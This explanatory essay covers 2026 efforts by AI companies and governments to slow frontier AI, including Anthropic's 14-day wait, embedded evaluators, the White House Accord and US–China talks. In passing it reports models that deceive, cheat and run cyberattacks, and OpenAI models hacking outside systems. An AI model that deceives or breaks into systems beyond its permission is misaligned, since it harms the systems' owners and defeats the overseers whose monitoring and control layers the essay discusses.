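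Anthropic's delay of its next model is a better test. The company moved the start of training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. If a similar delay set back Alder's release by eight weeks while Birch kept to its schedule, Alder would lose $1.6 billion, nearly half its profit on the model. Anthropic's actual loss could be much smaller, since it can keep improving and selling its current models. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company would have been ready to start in November.

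### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". More than 1,200 people eventually signed.

On 28 July the list had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy that akrolsmir posted as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed, as had Amodei and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Dean Ball had also signed, weeks after complaining that every week of government delay cost developers money. His two positions are compatible, because delaying one company's model lets its rivals catch up, while a shared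 slowdown need not.

Many of the signatories probably own shares in their employers, which a slowdown could make less valuable, so their support deserves more weight than it would if they had nothing to lose. But the letter doesn't show what most employees think. Only about 8% of OpenAI's staff had signed by 28 July, even assuming the company had hired nobody since the end of 2025, when it had about 4,000 employees. Nearly a quarter of all signatories were anonymous. Signing also didn't commit anyone to slowing down. The signatories asked governments for a common rule, and a company could let its staff sign and continue at full speed until governments adopted one.

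OpenAI helped with the wording of the letter, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. He told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. He thinks this would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

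He gave two reasons for acting then. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to 12 months.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
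2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other steps need a common rule. One obstacle is that companies that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking competition law. On the third step, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number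 of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

The embedded evaluators have offices, access badges and company laptops. They check whether the company follows its safety procedures, report incidents, and examine both the finished products and how the company trains its models. Amodei notes that bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks too. He considers embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement lasts only if each firm can detect cheating quickly, which supports his view.

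Even with evaluators inside OpenAI, Anthropic would learn whether its rival was respecting a limit only if the evaluators could report their findings to Anthropic, a regulator or the public. The rules for publication therefore matter as much as access. OpenAI's protocols cover publication, conflicts of interest and how to settle disputes, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company can also end it when it becomes inconvenient.

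### Five principles and a 14-day wait

At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, through a defined administrative process.
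3. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These principles go further than most of the laws that companies have accepted. Amodei proposes limits on the internal use of AI, even though a developer that expects such use to increase its lead has a strong reason to resist them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to be free to adopt stricter rules in most areas, and doesn't want compliance with a new law to protect companies from being sued. To keep China from catching up in the meantime, Amodei would rely on much the same controls on chips and distillation that Anthropic proposed in May. According to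 Stanton, his argument for a law is that "the defection of one company" could endanger the public even if all the others were careful.

Anthropic has begun to apply the fourth principle to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. The wait could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026).

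The wait delays Anthropic by less than 14 days, because its researchers can continue with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does. In *w* days of waiting, the researchers do work that would have taken *w/s* days with the new model, so the company falls behind by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model speeds up research by 20%, a 14-day wait delays the company by a little over two days. If the new model doubles the speed, the delay is seven days, and if it makes research ten times as fast, nearly 13. The rule therefore delays the company most when AI is improving itself most quickly, which is sensible, but the delay can never exceed the length of the wait.

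Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He supposes that self-improving AI would go through six more generations of Claude before reaching the level he fears, which he considers optimistic. Six waits would add at most 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step", so the two disagree less about the size of the step than about whether Anthropic should take a larger one alone.

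### What rival executives endorsed

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too. In November OpenAI named its first four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. A company can admit evaluators by itself without either, but a joint limit on speed might still need an exemption.

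Altman expects progress to remain rapid under pacing, but "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026). He didn't specify how much slower. In its policy paper that autumn, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI made detailed proposals on cybersecurity and promised others on pacing "soon".

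In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed a series of thresholds. Before passing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with people's ability to monitor the model.

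OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to help decide when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower scores are better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but companies would have to use the same test text and adjust for the different ways their models divide it into tokens. It can also fail to reflect dangerous progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI would also use other tests, but it did not say where the first threshold would be or what evidence would satisfy the monitoring check, so a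 company could support the proposal without knowing whether it would have to stop.

Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, but he didn't say what proof he would need or whether "every competitor" included Chinese companies. Elon Musk joined the call for slower development in September. Agreeing that AI should slow down does not by itself commit a company to a particular pace, date or inspector.

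Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News describes his vision of AI's future as more optimistic, and reports that some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. If those leaders are right, a careful company can protect the public by managing its own models well, and does not need to agree with its competitors on how fast to develop AI.

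One good argument for this position is that agreements between competitors to hold back new products usually harm customers, which is why competition law restricts them. A speed limit could also preserve the current ranking of companies. Meta released far fewer notable models than OpenAI in 2025, and it couldn't catch up if everyone had to advance at the same rate. But Meta's precautions can't protect anyone from a disaster caused by another developer. Some of Zuckerberg's staff seem to find this objection persuasive, since Meta AI's chief scientist and at least 61 other employees signed the letter asking for a slower pace.

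### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of how competition can improve safety the "race to the top". A company that adopts a good practice attracts staff, customers and favourable publicity, and its rivals copy the practice to avoid losing them. The company also publishes its safety research for others to use, so one careful company could make the whole industry safer without a law.

Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead the other companies about what recruits value.

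The public record provides better evidence that when one developer accepts limits, others follow. Within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such policies. Embedded evaluators spread even faster. OpenAI followed Anthropic within days and named its first evaluators two months later. Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain OpenAI's decision, because the Hugging Face incident had separately given OpenAI a strong reason to accept outside scrutiny.

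Rivals have mostly copied practices that barely slow a company down. Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate could have been the most burdensome part of its 2023 policy, and Anthropic later dropped it. By then, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written that their precautions could depend on what others did. There is no proof that Anthropic was copying them, but competitors can copy clauses that let them drop a commitment as easily as they can copy safeguards.

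A safety-minded company may also speed up the race. Amodei says being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but admits that it "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces others to copy its race towards superintelligence along with its safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks spreading them doesn't make up for the faster race.

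Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much Anthropic's example reduces the danger and how much the extra speed increases it, and nobody has measured either. If the example reduced the danger from every developer's models by a quarter, the extra speed would have to raise the danger by more than a third to leave the public worse off, since three-quarters of four-thirds is one. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at later stages by almost two-thirds. At that rate, bringing dangerous AI forward by between three and four months would cancel the benefit.

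Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its principles. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't. In a footnote, Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could stay a little behind the frontier and keep some of its influence while doing less to speed up the AI race. It would earn less, and it would have to accept that a rival might reach the most dangerous systems first.

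## How governments responded, and what a binding agreement would need

To set a common rule on AI, governments must agree that the danger is real and decide which precautions to require, who must take them, and how to check compliance. By December 2026 many governments had acknowledged the danger and some had endorsed precautions, but no international agreement had made a frontier developer slow down.

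### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union sent representatives to Bletchley Park in Britain for the first global summit on AI safety. China and the United States both signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments promised to study the risks and keep meeting, but they set no tests or limits.

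In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies went further and promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would choose for itself. Nobody had the power to reject a threshold that was too high.

By the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts were more interested in investment than in disasters. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government, by contrast, complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and neglected national security. Signing it would not have delayed any model, so the burden of complying can't explain either refusal.

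### Trump's answer to the executives

On 13 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower development, reporters asked Trump about it at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

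Trump also called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Chinese leaders and state media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". His remark appears in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted from a Chinese state newspaper, so it is better evidence of the official Chinese line than of independent opinion. But Amodei had given Chinese readers some reason for suspicion by combining his call for a slowdown with a request for tighter controls on chips and distillation.

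The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold developers accountable for what they built, but he also stressed staying ahead.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he prefers for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document consists of one page of commitments and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

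1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

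Banks use a similar arrangement, in which each layer checks the work of the people below it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee in direct contact with the auditors could have heard such warnings even if the executives ignored them.

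The accord is much weaker on what happens after an audit finds a problem. Suppose an auditor finds that monitoring at Alder, the invented firm, misses half of its models' attempts to break into other systems. The board committee is supposed to get the problem fixed, but none of the four layers requires Alder to stop training in the meantime. The accord gives no official the power to order a stop and sets no fine for continuing. It also doesn't limit how fast firms can develop AI.

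Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering doing so.

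Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown, yet he could sign the accord as readily as Amodei. An agreement that needs everyone's signature tends to require only what the least willing participant will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program".

### A telephone line to Beijing

The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled the next talks for November. American and Chinese economic officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

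Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into Chinese hospital computers, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered an attack. A prompt call could explain what had happened and help the hospitals recover. This is valuable because the security dilemma already gives each government reasons to suspect the other.

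The channel also doesn't weaken either country's position in the race, which helps explain why rivals could agree on it. But a government that reports an accident reveals a weakness, and perhaps a secret ability, so it may be tempted to call late or not at all. If nothing has gone wrong, the channel also gives neither government any information about how fast the other's developers are advancing.

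Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda of the May summit, but noted that former US officials were among those sceptical of official talks. The first round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no agreement. Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easier to agree on because neither country gained by handing that decision to a machine.

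The September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but some analysts told the Associated Press that the working groups and crisis-management arrangements were worthwhile (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The Star reported a week later that Trump was turning down calls for further joint work on safety.

### The Paris Call, the UN and two legislatures

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

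Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He can't impose one, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and both the United States and China can veto a Security Council resolution.

| Agreement | Danger it recognizes | Precaution | Who checks |
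|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models | More research and meetings | Nobody |
| Seoul company pledges, 2024 | Severe risks, as each company defines them | Stop if the risk exceeds the company's own threshold | Mainly the company |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks and hacking by the models themselves | Four layers of control | The company's auditor and board |
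| US–China channel, 2026 | AI incidents | Contact between governments | Nobody |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Serious incidents | Shared alerts, and outside tests "where appropriate" | No common inspector |

National laws could go further. China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That scope could matter a great deal, because a standard for training could cover systems that a company uses internally and never sells. But China already regulates AI partly for political reasons, and a law on content and product quality would do little to slow a race.

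In the United States, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A committee can issue a subpoena without the president's consent, so Congress could find out how developers follow the accord without passing a law. A new law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and an override would need many Republican votes.

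The accord may be the easiest text for Congress to start from, because Trump has already endorsed it. Making its four layers compulsory would bind companies that didn't sign and let courts punish any company that skipped its audit. But every company could still develop AI at full speed.

### Why the terms are so weak

Fear of losing the race to China only partly explains Trump's reluctance to agree to limits on AI. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), he called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. A government with that aim has good reason to refuse a limit that binds only its own companies. But if both countries slowed down equally, the American lead would stay the same. If Trump had taken the danger seriously and worried only about falling behind, he should at least have wanted to know what China would accept in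 return. His reluctance suggests that he thought China would cheat, or that he saw little danger to prevent.

His statements support the second possibility. Someone who doesn't expect the disasters to happen will see any delay as a waste, even if China delays too. Yet the accord he signed names biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that hack other systems, and his government took two Anthropic models off the market in June. He seems to accept some dangers while dismissing the idea that AI might destroy humanity. His disbelief is also connected to the race, since he described the warnings as a plot to help China.

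The administration also dislikes regulation in general. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing of the accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In January 2025 Trump had ordered federal agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for every new one. That order covered the whole economy, including many industries in which nobody fears a Chinese lead. But the administration also uses export controls against a single company's models, so it seems to object mainly to permanent rules rather than to government power. Permanent rules would restrict officials' freedom to make deals as well as companies' freedom to build.

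Some of the hesitation may come from honest doubt about which rules work. Even people who agree that AI should slow down disagree about how. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones, and to let a government agency lengthen the wait. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project likes the idea but considers it insufficient. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he says he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain abilities without enough safeguards. The science of risk assessment is still poor, so officials' judgements about whether safeguards were sufficient would be disputed. He still thinks the government should have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own work.

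Lifland's group has estimated how much delay several measures would bring.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait before using each improved model for research | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the rapid advance | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median results from a model with very wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait is generous, because it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The same model implies that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while research continues, delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A delay that looks like a large sacrifice may therefore gain very little time.

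These doubts are a good reason not to rush a particular speed limit into law. The administration's dislike of regulation and the companies' interest in keeping their promises voluntary better explain why the accord has no penalty for skipping an audit that all six companies agreed was worth having. The doubts don't explain it, and the race doesn't explain it well, since an audit takes far less time than the American lead. Fear of China and disbelief in the gravest dangers are more plausible as explanations for the missing speed limit, because a limit that bound only American companies could end the country's lead.

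France, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call despite its weak terms. Neither disbelief in the risks nor a general dislike of regulation explains why, since France is already subject to the EU's AI Act and both companies say they want binding rules. But a strict promise would have bound them while Google, Meta, the United States and China stayed free to continue, which companies' conditional commitments are meant to avoid. Doubt about the right rules may have contributed, as may the ordinary vagueness of diplomatic declarations. Still, the fact that signatories who say they want strong terms accepted weak ones is some of the best evidence that competition, and not just Trump, stands in the way of a binding agreement.

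### Checking that everyone complies

A suspicious rival must be able to check that a binding limit is being kept. Training a very large model is fairly hard to hide because it needs so many chips. California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. If an agreement set its limit there, a chip that can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and in practice achieves 40% of that, would need about 8,000 years to reach it. A secret cluster of 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days, and one of 100,000 would need 29. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the larger cluster needs 140 megawatts, as much electricity as a small city. Inspectors could look for signs of such a site in chip sales, power connections and satellite pictures.

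A fixed limit on computing would gradually become less effective as methods improved. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after two years about 11,000 chips could do in 29 days what once took 100,000 chips the same time. The limit would have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips.

Other rules require them to see much more.

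| Rule | What inspectors need to examine | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test before release | The finished model | Use the model internally without releasing it |
| Cap on the size of a training run | Chips, electricity and training records | Use a hidden data centre or divide the work |
| Wait before a new model does AI research | Records of how staff and AI agents use it | Disguise the research or rename the model |
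| Cap on computing for all AI research | What every large group of chips is doing | Record research as work for customers |

The rules lower in the table would do more to slow AI that improves itself, but they are harder to check. An embedded evaluator could read an American developer's internal records. The US and Chinese governments are much less likely to give each other's inspectors that access, because an inspector who sees enough to find cheating may also see enough to steal the research. One possible compromise is for inspectors to count chips in the other country and use sealed devices that report only the general type of work the chips are doing. Both governments would need time to examine and test the devices before trusting them.

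Verification has to catch large violations soon enough for the other side to respond before it falls too far behind, but it doesn't have to catch every violation. An inspection system that took a year to notice a secret project would be nearly useless to a country with a lead of only six to nine months, though it might be good enough for one that was five years ahead.

### Letting competitors agree

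American companies that want to slow AI development together, without waiting for a treaty, face a legal obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can be fined $100 million or more, its executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If Alder and Birch privately agreed to release no new models for a year, they would save billions on training while customers paid for ageing products. A prosecutor could treat this as an ordinary cartel, even if the companies described it as a safety measure.

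AI companies that agreed to slow development might violate US antitrust law even if their aim was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and companies can't excuse a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Companies that defended a slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

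The law still leaves a good deal of room for cooperation. Competitors can usually share safety research and help write testing standards, and they can jointly ask the government for a law. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, although a favourable answer doesn't stop customers from suing. The regular meetings in the White House Accord are probably legal as long as the companies discuss how to test models and not when to release them.

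Amodei has asked Washington for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety. One model is the Defense Production Act of 1950, a wartime law that lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and give those that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general first has to find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

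An antitrust waiver for AI should cover only specific dangerous work, expire after a year or two, and require government officials to attend the meetings and publish the terms. Without these conditions, the leading companies could use safety as an excuse to divide up the market. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid most of this problem, because companies wouldn't need a private agreement. A waiver is therefore most useful as a stopgap while Congress is still debating such a law.

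### Sharing technology with the country behind

A treaty with China raises a different difficulty. If both countries stopped advancing their AI, the United States would keep its lead and China would be committing to stay second, so China would need a reason to agree. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) proposes a trade in which the country behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

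The reference is to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, with help from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

An example with invented numbers shows why sharing can work when money can't. Suppose the first country to build a powerful AI gains 100. The country that is behind has a 20% chance of building it first, and if both race, each loses 15 to the spending and danger.

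1. **Racing.** The country behind can expect 20 − 15 = 5, and the leader 80 − 15 = 65.
2. **Room for a deal.** If the country behind stays out, the leader gets 100. The leader gains 35, and the country behind needs more than 5 to agree, so both could benefit from a bargain.
3. **Paying in instalments.** The leader could promise 15 over several years. But the country behind has stopped its research, so its chance of winning falls, say to 10%. Racing is now worth 10 − 15 = −5 to it. It can no longer threaten to race, so the leader stops paying. The country behind can foresee this and refuses the deal.
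4. **Paying everything at once.** The country behind can take the money and race anyway, and no court can make it stop. The leader foresees this and doesn't pay.
5. **Sharing discoveries.** The leader regularly shares technology that is worth 15 to the country behind and costs the leader 10. The country behind gets 15 and the leader gets 90, so both do better than by racing. The shared knowledge also keeps the country behind close enough to have a 20% chance if it re-enters the race. If the leader stops sharing, the other country starts racing again and the leader's expected gain falls to 65. The leader therefore has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

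The threat to resume the race enforces the bargain, as a court would enforce a private contract. Stafford and Trager also find that such bargains can survive even if neither country monitors the other perfectly.

They find that when the prize for winning is large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The next table uses the same prize and the same offer, which adds 15 to one country's payoff and takes 10 from the other's. In the top row, the trailing country's project is so small that racing lowers each country's payoff by only 2.

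| Chance that the country behind wins | What it gains by racing | What the race costs the leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 7 | The leader won't give up 10 to prevent a loss of 7, so they race |
| 20% | 5 | 35 | Both accept the deal |
| 45% | 30 | 60 | The country behind rejects an offer worth 15, so they race |

In the bottom row, the leader would gladly offer more. But to make the offer attractive, it would have to share at least twice as much, which could help its rival catch up and win.

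China is probably closer to the bottom row than the top. Its models are only months behind, so it can make a strong threat, but it would also take a lot to persuade it. The bargain also conflicts with current American policy, which is to deny China chips and stop it from copying models.

Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology, where the separation sometimes failed. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI system that designs medicines might help to design a toxin, and one that repairs software can find weaknesses to attack. The United States could more safely share finished medicines, results from climate models, methods for making AI systems safe, or supervised access to models that run on American computers. But supervised access is easy to cut off and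 teaches the user little about building AI, so it would do less to preserve China's ability to resume the race, which is what makes the leader keep its promise.

The larger problem is that this bargain removes only one competitor. The leader keeps working towards the dangerous technology, so China would still be exposed to an American accident and might face a United States with a decisive strategic advantage. Civilian technology is poor compensation for those risks, so a great power would probably insist on limits for the leader too, with sharing as an extra inducement. For example, the United States could sell more chips to Chinese data centres that admit inspectors, while both countries observed the same cap on research.

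### Whether the American lead can buy enough time

Amodei puts coordination among democratic countries ahead of an agreement with China. He considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can make AI safe with the right choices (Amodei). A limit on American companies would cover most of the world's advanced computing power and the most capable current models, so it could reduce much of the immediate danger without China's consent.

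The AI Futures Project would approach China first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was still determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Suppose American developers lead by L months and slow to a fraction v of full speed, while China does not slow at all. The lead lasts L/(1 − v) months, and in that time American developers make L months less progress than they would have at full speed. Safety researchers therefore gain L extra months, whether developers slow down a little for a long time or stop completely for a short one. An eight-month lead lasts 16 months at half speed and eight months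 if developers stop completely, but safety researchers gain eight months either way.

If half of China's progress depends on following American models, the extra time doubles to 16 months. Anthropic hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would match the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. Lifland expects to need many years, longer than any plausible lead, so in his view a deal with China is necessary however well export controls work.

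Nobody knows which of them is right about the research. If Amodei is too optimistic, the United States may use up its lead before the safety problem is solved, and then have to negotiate with a rival that has caught up. If Lifland is too pessimistic, a pause would delay useful technology and give up part of the lead for little benefit. A complete stop during six months of talks would use up at least two-thirds of a six-to-nine-month lead if China kept going at full speed.

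The case for opening talks early is stronger than the case for pausing development first. American negotiators can discuss inspections and test monitoring equipment with their Chinese counterparts while developers in both countries keep working. A pause might make the American offer more believable in Beijing, where officials have dismissed talk of a slowdown as a way to hold China back. Tighter chip controls make the offer less believable, but they also give the United States something to trade. Even on Amodei's timetable, an agreement with China would need a working verification system within a year or two, and engineers from both countries would have to start building it well before their leaders were ready to sign.
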